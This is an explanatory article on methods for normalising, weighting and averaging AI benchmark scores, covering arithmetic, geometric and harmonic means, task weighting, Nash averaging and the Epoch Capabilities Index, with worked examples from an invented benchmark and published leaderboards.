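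With fixed references, A would have stayed at 0.60 and B at 0.825 whatever E had scored. This protection against irrelevant models is a considerable advantage, since researchers choose which rivals to include in a paper. A researcher could add E deliberately to make A win, but adding an old model like E just for completeness would have the same effect.

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) also notes that one very bad algorithm can push all the others close to 1 and make a task look easy. Normalising by the lowest and highest possible scores instead would stop the scale from depending on which algorithms are present, but the paper points out that normalised scores may then cluster in different ranges on different tasks. Suppose possible scores run from −100 to 10 on one task, where random behaviour scores about 0, and from 10 to 1,000 on another, where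 it scores about 20. Random behaviour would then have a normalised score of about 0.91 on the first and 0.01 on the second.

Researchers still use worst-to-best scaling. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) compares 56 methods for deciding which laboratory experiment to run next, using records from 15 completed research campaigns. The paper sensibly always calculates the range from all 56 methods, so the scale doesn't depend on which ones appear in a graph.

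One of the 56 methods chooses experiments at random. On four of the campaigns it did so badly that the researchers left it out of a graph of the raw results, because including it would have squeezed the other methods into a narrow band. They kept it in the normalisation, where it presumably has the same effect. If so, those four campaigns influence the ranking of the other methods less than campaigns where random choice did fairly well.

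### Ratios and the geometric mean

Computer engineers argued about normalisation decades before AI researchers did. They usually divide a machine's time on each program by a reference machine's time, then average the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and that the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) avoids them.

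The example below uses two of the machines in Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to machine 1 | 1 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to machine 2 | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, relative to either | 1 | 1 |

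Machine 2 takes ten times as long as machine 1 on the first program and a tenth as long on the second. If machine 1 is the reference, the arithmetic mean of machine 2's ratios, 10 and 0.1, is 5.05, so machine 2 looks about five times slower. If machine 2 is the reference, machine 1's ratios are 0.1 and 10, so machine 1 looks about five times slower. The geometric mean is √(10 × 0.1) = 1 whichever machine is the reference, so the two look equally fast.

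This works with any reference and any number of tasks, as *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) shows in a short derivation. If model A scores a₁, a₂, … on n tasks, model B scores b₁, b₂, … and the reference scores r₁, r₂, …, then dividing A's geometric mean by B's gives

[(a₁/r₁)(a₂/r₂)…]^(1/n) / [(b₁/r₁)(b₂/r₂)…]^(1/n) = [(a₁/b₁)(a₂/b₂)…]^(1/n)

Every r appears once above the line and once below it, so the references cancel.

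SPEC, a non-profit organisation that sets standard tests for computers, relies on this property. SPEC (2026) released CPU 2026, its latest set of processor tests, in May 2026. The reference machine is an old Lenovo server with a chip from 2019. It took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello. Another computer took about 2,956 seconds, so its ratio is 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of such ratios. SPEC says any two computers would compare the same way with a different reference machine. Nematallah therefore considers the reference superfluous, though a score of 12.70 is easier to read than a time in seconds.

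The geometric mean is particularly useful when there is no natural reference. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares the speed of different correct repairs to the same software. No repair is the obvious standard, so the study uses geometric means, which lead to the same conclusion whichever repair's time is in the denominator.

On the raw scores in the invented benchmark, the geometric means are 50.5 for A, 49.7 for B and 46.6 for C, and dividing by any reference model's scores would leave them in that order. But ratios make sense only if a score of zero means no ability, and random guessing on the yes/no questions scores 50 on average. Subtracting 50 from each yes/no score before calculating the geometric means changes them to 33.5, 36.0 and 30.4, which puts B in the lead.

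Dividing each task's scores by the gap between reference scores can therefore change the order of models under an arithmetic mean, and subtracting a reference score can change it under a geometric mean. Neither mean's order is affected by the other operation. Engineers comparing run times can avoid the problem because run times have a natural zero, but percentages on a multiple-choice test don't have one.

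If a model scores zero on one task, its geometric mean is zero however well it does on the rest. *When Agents Fail* (2026) acknowledges this property in its own geometric index. Models that solve nothing on a hard coding test would therefore all tie for last place overall. Negative normalised scores don't work in a geometric mean either.

Forecasting errors are better suited to ratios, because a perfect forecast has an error of zero. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) divide each model's error on each of 100 forecasting tasks by the error of Seasonal Naive, a simple method that repeats the values from the previous season. They take the geometric mean of these ratios and subtract it from 1, so a score of 0.3 means the model's errors are typically 30% smaller than Seasonal Naive's. They clip each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating. They point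 out that the ranking is independent of the baseline only if no ratio is clipped, because clipping stops the baseline's error from cancelling out when models are compared.

### Whether the geometric mean measures the right thing

Smith objected that the geometric mean may be consistent but is "consistently wrong". The two machines in the example have equal geometric means, but someone who needs to run both programs will wait 1,001 seconds on machine 1 and 110 seconds on machine 2. Smith also took an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which two programs are weighted 60% and 40%. The weighted average times on three processors are 28, 38 and 32, so the second processor is the slowest, but it has the lowest weighted geometric mean, which makes it look the fastest.

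Smith proposed adding up the times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, if at all. The equivalent for speeds is the harmonic mean, which is the number of speeds divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It gives the correct overall speed when each program does the same amount of work.

Nematallah replies that total time is the right measure only if people run the programs one after another in those proportions. Programs in a standard test usually have arbitrary lengths. On one computer, a SPEC program based on the Perl language takes 503 seconds and a video-compression program takes 113, but that doesn't make Perl 4.5 times as important. A given percentage improvement should therefore count equally on both, as it does with the geometric mean. Nematallah recommends an arithmetic or harmonic mean when absolute changes matter, such as when the tasks are parts of a single job.

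The choice between arithmetic and harmonic means usually makes little difference, but it can matter to a buyer. Nematallah found a strong correlation between the two across the published results of more than 9,000 machines. Yet a Supermicro server had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC's harmonic mean was 19% higher.

The same disagreement also arises in tests of AI agents that make software faster. *GSO* (2025) gives the example of an agent that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which looks excellent, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2. If each test originally took one second, the pair now takes just over ten seconds instead of two, so the program is five times slower overall, as the harmonic mean indicates. GSO uses the harmonic mean for this kind of reason, and that choice seems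 right when a user will run both parts of the program.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two averages for agents that speed up scientific programs, and each gives a different winner. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved an average of 67.4% of the original running time over 32 tasks, against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus had the higher geometric mean speed-up, 3.94 against 3.83.

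The share of time saved is a normalised score. The lower reference is the original program's time, and the upper reference is an impossible program that takes no time. On this scale, a program made ten times faster scores 0.9 and one made 100 times faster scores 0.99, so the second tenfold speedup adds only 0.09. With a geometric mean of the speedups, going from 10 to 100 on a task raises the mean by the same factor as going from 1 to 10.

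The two averages also treat failures differently. A failure scores zero on the first measure but counts as a speed-up of 1 in the geometric mean, the same as leaving the program alone. Liu and colleagues counted three of Opus's runs as failures because Anthropic's safety system stopped them. On the other 29 tasks, Opus's geometric mean works out at about 4.5. A user who can rerun a blocked task with another model may prefer Opus, but one who needs every task to finish at the first attempt has good reason to choose Sonnet.

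Liu and colleagues also recalculated the time saved against a different reference, a version of each program in which they had changed the configuration but not the code. Every agent's average fell by between 0.5 and 2.4 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had led GLM-5.3 by 40.1% to 39.7%, but with the new reference it trailed by 37.7% to 38.3%. Neither order is reliable, because repeated runs of two other agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. The Claude models led the rest by enough to stay ahead with either reference.

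AgentHPOBench has a similar reversal with a larger gap. Besides the bounded normalised score, Huai and colleagues report each agent's result as a percentage of the upper reference, averaged over the tasks. Phi-4-14B, a small open-weight model, beats Kimi-2.6 by 0.130 to 0.110 on the normalised score but loses by 66.9% to 70.4% on the percentage measure. Both measures use the same 30 tasks and the same upper references, but only the normalised score subtracts the starting result and limits how much a disastrous result on one task can lower the score.

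## What giving every task the same weight does

Suppose the invented benchmark contains 1,000 quiz questions, 500 yes/no questions, 100 coding exercises and 400 puzzles. A researcher could score each model by the percentage of all 2,000 items it got right, or by the average of its four task scores.

| Model | Correct answers | Pooled score | Mean of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,120 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
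| B | 1,123 | 56.15 | 51.25 |
| C | 953 | 47.65 | 47.5 |

B wins by three answers when all the answers are pooled, but A wins when every task has the same weight. Pooling gives the quiz half the total weight and coding a twentieth, perhaps only because quiz questions are easier to write. Equal task weighting, also called a macro-average, stops the largest task from deciding the result.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, gave every task the same weight in its average. In *Average Column*, a user, DaytonaPhil, called this average "statistically invalid" and asked for its removal. The maintainers kept it, replying that they wanted to average across "capabilities" and so treated each task as one block, regardless of how many questions it had.

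That aim is reasonable, but equal weighting makes the result noisier. If each task's items are a random sample, B's pooled score has a standard error of about 1.1 points and its four-task mean about 1.5. About two thirds of the variance in that mean comes from coding, which has only 100 items. Pooling is also the better choice when the items match what a user will ask, in the same proportions.

### Near-copies of a task

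When every task has equal weight, an ability tested by more tasks counts for more in the overall score. If the benchmark's designer splits the puzzle task into three nearly identical tasks, puzzles count three times as much as an ability tested by one task, even if every model does as well on each new task as it did on the original.

| Model | Normalised mean, four tasks | With the puzzles split into three |
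|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.575 | 0.55 |

A now wins because half the tasks are puzzles. The reference models and the three models' abilities have not changed.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding a slight variant of one task reverses the ranking of three models. The models average 86, 85 and 84 on the original three tasks, and 84, 85 and 88 once a variant of the third task is added.

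Something similar may have happened on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that two of them, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall ranking much the same (Kendall correlation of 0.946), but the top model fell to fourth.

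Sha and Zhao also estimated how many independent things the six tests measured. They split the variation in the scores into uncorrelated components and calculated 1 / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the share of the variation in component i. The result for the leaderboard was 1.7. It would have been 1 if a single component accounted for all the variation and 6 if six components had equal shares.

However, tests of different abilities can also correlate strongly, because large models tend to be better than small ones at nearly everything. The correlation depends too on which models are in the sample. Scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known ones. The evidence that BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap is more convincing, because their correlation was at least 0.88 in all seven groups of models that Sha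 and Zhao checked. Even so, someone who cares about both reasoning and knowledge could defend keeping both tests.

### Grouping related tasks

The simplest remedy is to average related tasks first and then average the groups. If the three puzzle tasks form one group, the means return to their original values, and B wins again.

Some tasks in VTAB, an image benchmark, overlap. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) describe three pairs of tasks that use the same images. In one pair, which uses computer-drawn scenes called CLEVR, models count the objects in one task and judge their distance in the other. Dehghani and colleagues point out that such pairs give extra weight to one kind of image, and suggest grouping tasks by domain.

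VTAB has three categories, with seven photograph tasks, four specialist tasks and eight scene tasks. A plain average gives the scene tasks 42% of the weight and the specialist tasks 21%. Averaging within each category first would give each category a third of the weight, but each specialist task would then count twice as much as each scene task.

Weighting the tasks differently would not obviously be an improvement. Zhai and colleagues tried more complex ways of combining the scores, found that the models' relative performance did not change, and kept the plain mean. Tasks that share images can also test different skills. Dehghani and colleagues worry about the extra weight on CLEVR because scores on its distance task correlate negatively with the overall score, but that could equally mean the task measures something the others miss.

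Subject labels are also an unreliable guide to grouping tasks. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but Sha and Zhao found that model rankings on those subjects had an average correlation of 0.95. BigCodeBench tests only practical programming, yet it had the most varied results of their 22 benchmarks.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes calculating weights from the similarity between tasks, so that near-copies share weight. Someone still has to choose a measure of similarity, and no rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Suppose one task stands apart and three resemble each other. If two of the three are nearly identical, halving the weight at each stage gives the lone task 1/2, the third task 1/4 and the near-identical pair 1/8 each. If the three are all equally alike, each should get 1/6. As the three become more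 alike, the two cases become indistinguishable, but their weights stay different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for a weaker rule, under which adding a near-copy can shift weight among its neighbours but hardly affects distant tasks.

Lin and Lin tested a version of this idea on their table of developer-reported scores. They used software to compare written descriptions of the benchmarks, and gave a benchmark less weight if its description closely resembled others. Taking eight benchmarks one at a time, they then added four exact copies and ranked the 354 model configurations again. The copies moved each model by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with similarity weights.

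Similarity weights can do worse than equal weights when scores are missing. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, similarity weights moved models slightly more than equal weights did (0.76 places against 0.68). The original and its four copies each get a fifth of the benchmark's weight, so the benchmark counts for a fifth of what it should for a model that reports only the original. Lin and Lin cut the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it reports. This protects the ranking against repeated benchmarks, but neither version of the weights clearly beat equal weights at predicting how models would rank on other benchmarks.

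### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed Nash averaging, a method that finds duplicates from the scores alone. It treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players.

1. Put the scores on every task on a common scale.
2. One player picks a model and the other picks a task, without seeing each other's choice. The first player wins the model's score on that task, and the second loses the same amount. Both can choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like.
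3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, use the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
4. Use the second player's probabilities as the task weights. A model's rating is its weighted average score.

In the invented benchmark, using the normalised scores, the second player never picks the quiz or coding, because every model does at least as well on them as on the yes/no questions. That leaves the yes/no questions and the puzzles. If the second player always picked the yes/no questions, the first would pick B, which scores 0.9. The second would then switch to the puzzles, where B scores only 0.6, and the first would respond with A, which scores 1.2 there. The players stop gaining from such switches when the second picks the yes/no questions with probability 6/13 and the puzzles with probability 7/13.

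With those weights, A and B both have a rating of 0.74 and C has 0.32. Splitting the puzzles into three identical tasks would divide the puzzles' 7/13 weight among them and leave all the ratings unchanged. The method also handles Balduzzi and colleagues' near-copy example, rating all three models at about 85 with or without the extra task.

But the tie between A and B is odd, since B is ahead on three of the four tasks. They tie because two of those three tasks get no weight, and because the first player will mix two models only if they have the same payoff, so some of the best models will often tie. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, a human tied for first place with the best programs. They suggested that AI had not yet surpassed humans at these games. The tie is weak evidence for that, because the method chooses the games hardest for the leading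 players and then gives those players equal ratings.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reports more problems with Nash averaging. With eight programs on the same number of Atari games, the method used only four games and produced a four-way tie for first. When a human and a program that played at random were added, it again used four games, but only one was the same. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, it used two tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping. That was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

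The method also doesn't remove the need to normalise scores. Lanctot and colleagues point out that on raw Atari scores, the method would put all the weight on a skiing game in which every score is below −10,000. On the invented benchmark's raw scores, A and C would tie at 43.6, and B, which wins on normalised scores, would come last with 38.7.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the scores can also cause sudden changes in the ratings. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that methods of this kind guarantee nothing once a copy differs even slightly from the original, as real near-copies do.

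Protection from copies still matters where anyone can add test items. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that a visitor to Chatbot Arena could inflate a model's score by submitting many similar requests that it handles well. They extend the approach to games with more than two players, so it can cover two competing models and the request they both answer.

### Tasks on which models barely differ

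A task's nominal weight doesn't determine how much it affects a ranking. The gap between two models' means is

Σ wₜ(aₜ − bₜ)

where wₜ is the weight of task t, and aₜ and bₜ are the two models' scores on it. If the scores are equal, the task contributes nothing, however large its weight.

Dehghani and colleagues note that averaging gives more influence to tasks with more room for improvement. In ARC Prize's November results, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 tied on the first of three tests, and Gemini led by 0.4 points on the second and 1.4 on the third. In a plain average, the third test would account for 78% of the gap between the models. Normalising can offset this if the reference models also score close together on the tasks where the compared models do, but a small reference gap magnifies noise.

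This often helps the evaluator, because a test that every leading model has nearly mastered does little to show which is best. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) makes it an explicit rule in a system developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The system turns scores into head-to-head wins, in which a tiny lead counts the same as a huge one, so without a correction a nearly solved test would keep its full influence. Hudson therefore sets a benchmark's weight by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the ten best recent models' scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with 0.9 for spread, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for newness gets a weight of only 0.054, even though it separates the best models well.

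### Weights chosen for a purpose

Equal weights are also a judgement about what matters, and few users would choose them. A bank choosing a model to check documents for compliance has little reason to give competitive programming the same weight as reading long texts. Hudson assigns 452 public benchmarks to 41 kinds of work and combines those into profiles for 38 areas of banking. Lanctot and colleagues also want users to set the weights. They argue that a method whose results don't change when a task is duplicated gives users no way to make an important task count for more.

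The objection is that anyone who can adjust the weights can often choose the winner. In the invented benchmark, C's normalised score overtakes B's once coding has more than 50% of the total weight, and A's overtakes B's once the puzzles have more than about 45%, if the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally in each case. A's developer could say that the benchmark emphasises reasoning, and C's developer could say that it emphasises useful work. Leaving a task out is the extreme case of adjusting the weights, because it gives that task a weight of zero.

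Sha and Zhao tested how much the choice of weights affects the winner on the Open LLM Leaderboard by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for its six tests. The winner changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. Many of these sets were lopsided in ways that would be hard to justify. When the weights stayed fairly close to equal, the winner changed in 12% of the draws. The model that won with equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, so equal weighting would have been a poor guide for a user who mainly needed mathematics.

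The risk of adjustable weights depends mostly on who sets them. A bank choosing a model for its own use has no reason to rig the result, while a developer announcing a new model does. The developer's weights would be more credible if it published them before testing and also reported the equally weighted result.

A fixed formula like Hudson's also leaves less room for manipulation, but someone still has to decide which benchmarks belong to which kind of work, and a benchmark assigned to several kinds counts in full towards each. The formula can also work against the purpose of the weights. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised compliance test would get a low weight if few developers reported scores on it, even though a bank might care about it more than any other test.

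## How current benchmarks normalise their scores

The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw scores until 2024, when its second version introduced normalisation. On each test, the score expected from random guessing became 0 and a perfect score became 100. On a test with two options per question, a raw score of 50 became 0 and 75 became 50. Tests such as MATH, where models write their own answers, kept their raw scores because guessing earns nothing.

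Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains the change with two imaginary models. The first scores 0 on a hard test with written answers and 52 on a hard two-option test, and the second scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw mean, 26 to 25, although its 52 is barely better than guessing. After normalising, Hugging Face puts the second model ahead, with a mean of 5 against almost 0.

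That result depends on clipping, which counts any score below chance as 0. Without it, the second model's 40 becomes −20 and its mean falls to −5, below the first model's 2. Clipping makes sense, since a score of 40 is probably bad luck, but it slightly favours models that guess. On 100 two-option questions, a model that guesses every answer would average about 4 normalised points, because clipping removes the negative scores that would offset its lucky ones.

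### How subtracting chance changes the weights

Hugging Face acknowledges that normalising changes the weight of each test. On a two-option test, each raw point becomes two normalised points, because only 50 points separate chance from a perfect score. A raw point becomes 1.33 points with four options and 1.11 with ten, and stays one point on a written test.

In the invented four-task benchmark, guessing raises scores only on the yes/no questions. Normalising doubles B's seven-point lead over A on that task to 14 points, which cancels A's overall lead. A and B then both have a mean of 43.5, and C has 37.75.

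The extra weight is justified if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that knows 40% of the answers on a two-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%, and normalising recovers the 40%. But normalising also doubles the sampling noise. With 500 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of 2.1 raw points, or 4.3 normalised points.

Normalising also changed which tests looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro to MATH and GPQA, a test of expert-level science. Most models were scoring close to chance on GPQA, which was not apparent from the raw scores. Hugging Face also noticed that Llama-3-70B-Instruct's normalised GPQA score was 15 points lower than that of the pretrained model it came from (4.92 against 19.67). Each GPQA question has four options, so the raw scores would have been about 28.7% and 39.8%, a gap of 11 points.

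Benchmarks that use chance and perfection as references don't have to replace them when better models appear. These references also don't depend on how well anyone tested a reference model. But normalising with them doesn't adjust for how hard a point is to gain, so A's 30-point lead on the puzzles keeps its full size.

The first version of the leaderboard had another fault that normalisation couldn't have repaired. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test software stopped reading an answer at a particular marker, which penalised models that gave long answers. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on GSM8K but later did quite well on the harder MATH problems.

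### Moving the target during development

Reflection AI's summary score for Beam leaves normalised scores unclipped, so they can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The invented model D would score 1.81 with the references used earlier.

Reflection first averages the normalised scores within categories such as safety and instruction following, then averages the category scores. A test in a small category therefore counts for more than a test in a large one, as with VTAB's groups of tasks.

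Replacing the upper reference with a stronger model changes these weights again. Suppose the stronger model scores 90 on the quiz, 90 on the yes/no questions and 80 on coding, but still 60 on the puzzles. The gaps on the first three tasks grow while the gap on the puzzles stays the same, so the puzzles count for relatively more. A then leads B by 0.41 to 0.39, whereas B led by 0.825 to 0.60 with the old reference.

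Reflection also used the overall score as a target to improve on, so a change of reference could affect which version of the model the developers keep. Such a change is defensible, because a test on which the old target is easy to beat may deserve less attention.

Reflection used this score internally and compared models on individual tests by their ordinary scores. A developer has less to gain from a flattering scale when only its own staff see the scores.

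### Measuring progress towards a published result

On AgentHPOBench, an agent scores 0 for matching the result of the starting settings and 1 for matching the original researchers' published result. In the main experiment, Huai and colleagues gave each run only about 10% of the original training but still set the score of 1 at the published result. An agent can therefore score below 1 because of the shorter training as well as poor settings.

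With full training, Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean score rose from 0.407 to 0.472. It still beat the starting settings on 23 of the 30 tasks, the same number as before.

The choice between the two references also affects which software looks best for running an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 with the benchmark's own harness and 0.332 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But as a percentage of the published result, its score was higher with Claude Code (82.2%) than with the benchmark's harness (79.5%).

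AgentHPOBench gives each task equal weight, while Beam's summary gives each category equal weight. Applying Beam's rule to AgentHPOBench's published category scores leaves the top five of the 12 agents in the same order but moves GLM-5.1 from eighth place to last. It received the minimum score of −1 on both graph-learning tasks, which make up a fifteenth of the total weight under AgentHPOBench's rule and a seventh under Beam's.

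### When experts disagree about the right answer

A single published result makes a poor upper reference when experts can reasonably reach different conclusions. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) compares an agent's work with prize-winning papers on the same modelling problem. It replaced a single reference paper with panels of one to 18 papers (median four) and averages the agent's agreement with each.

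In one problem, the agent must determine whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of the 11 prize-winning papers found support for it, but the eleventh, which the benchmark had previously used as its only reference, did not. An agent that agrees with the majority now scores 10/11 (0.909), and one that agrees with the old reference scores 1/11 (0.091). The benchmark's creators concede that this measures which valid statistical test the agent chose rather than the quality of its work. Scoring against all 11 papers is fairer to agents that reach the usual conclusion, but it still penalises a defensible minority view.

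The benchmark then measures each agent's gain over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a fixed score of 1. On tasks where Flash is less than 0.10 below the maximum, the benchmark uses the plain difference between the agent's score and Flash's, limited to 0.10 in either direction. Because this limit applies only to those tasks, it doesn't reduce large gains on others.

### Dividing by the cost of a model

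EngGPT2, a language model from the Italian company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters, but only about three billion are active at a time. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) compare the model with larger rivals by averaging each model's normalised test scores and dividing the average by the amount of training data. A second measure divides the average by the number of active parameters instead.

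These measures can be useful to someone with a small budget, but the divisor strongly affects the result. EngGPT2 trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so a Qwen3 model would need an average score 14.4 times as high to match EngGPT2 on the first measure. That is impossible if EngGPT2 averages more than 7% of the maximum score.

Dividing a score by the amount of training data makes the zero point important. EngGPT2 scored about 25% on the knowledge test MMLU early in its training, the level expected from guessing, and roughly 55% by the end of the main training. If it still scored 25% after 0.1 trillion tokens, that early version would get 250 points per trillion tokens, against 22 for the later one. Subtracting the chance score first would give much more sensible values of 0 and 12.

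Ciarfaglia and colleagues controlled the test conditions more carefully, running every model both with the same answering settings and with the best settings for that model. This limits the risk of a lucky baseline, but the efficiency measures still depend just as much on their divisors.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

All these rules need a way to handle missing scores, because a plain average is misleading when one model was tested on easier benchmarks than another. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an index score.

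The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The table shows two benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes.

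| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

The method estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best explain all the observed scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models link them, for example a third model that was tested on some of the benchmarks used for each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It chose the values that made the squared prediction errors small. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

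The scores alone can't fix the scale. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C₁ and C₂ are their estimated abilities on the original scale, any other model's index is

130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

This is the formula for a normalised score, multiplied by 20 and with 130 added. But Epoch applies it once, to the overall ability, whereas Beam's rule applies it to each task separately. The choice of anchors therefore doesn't affect the tasks' weights or the order of the models, as long as the second anchor is more capable than the first. The anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

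The weights come from the data instead. A steep benchmark gives a lot of information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but little about models far above or below it. Near-identical benchmarks remain a problem because the fit treats each one as separate evidence. The list includes old and new versions of two FrontierMath tests, so a model with scores on both versions may have its mathematical ability counted twice.

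### Developers' selected results in the index

Some of Epoch AI's scores come from developers, who may publish only favourable results. Epoch acknowledges in its *FAQ* that relying on these scores alone could bias the index. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, and both sources include scores regardless of how well a model does.

Adjusting for how easy each test is should reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the index can't detect when a developer has left out the tests its model did badly on. The 2025 paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. If Anthropic reported mainly coding results and Google mainly image results, both companies' models would look more capable than they are.

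A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index. This rule prevents a ranking based on one or two results, but as published it doesn't require any of the four scores to be independent. Scores from outside sources may also come from different harnesses, so the harness may account for part of a model's estimated ability.

Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. It thinks developers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail the leading closed ones.

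### One ability or several

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. In the 2025 paper, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is good for such a simple formula, but specialised models could account for some of the remaining variation, and Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index.

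Epoch AI publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, so a model might score 155 on the general index but 160 in mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' abilities. This makes them useful for comparing models within a field, but Epoch says they can't show long-term trends in different fields.

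Humans fit the single scale less well, since some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A post on the website LessWrong, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, calls putting humans and AI models on one axis "quite objectionable" and instead estimates four abilities for each test-taker. Producing a single ranking then requires someone to decide how much each ability matters.

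A model's index value can also change when its own results don't. Epoch repeats the whole fit as it adds new scores, which may change the estimated difficulty of an old benchmark and therefore the estimated abilities of the models tested on it.

### Ten tasks out of 498

Bad results on a few tasks can dominate a score if the designer sets no effective limit on them. This happened with SWE-fficiency, which tests whether AI agents can make real software faster. For each of its 498 tasks, it divides the speed-up from the agent's changes by the speed-up from an expert's, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with any ratio below 0.001 raised to 0.001.

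A harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio, where the ratio is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's. A task adds 1 to that sum if the agent matches the expert, and 0.5 if the agent achieves twice the expert's speed-up. However fast the agent's program is, beating the expert on a task lowers the sum by less than 1 compared with matching the expert. But a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice what the sum would be if the agent matched the expert on every task in the benchmark.

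In the results, a failed attempt counts as leaving the program unchanged, so its speed-up is 1 and its ratio is one divided by the expert's speed-up. Failing a task that the expert made twice as fast adds 2 to the sum, while failing one that the expert made 500 times as fast adds 500. An agent's score can therefore depend heavily on whether it happens to fail tasks where the expert achieved a very large speed-up.

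Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated each task's share of the sum for eight public entries, which used the same agent software with different models. The ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for 33.6%. Matching the expert on that one task would have raised the model's overall score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

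They then raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible result added 2 to the sum instead of 1,000.

| Model | Official score | Official rank | Rank with minimum of 0.5 | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
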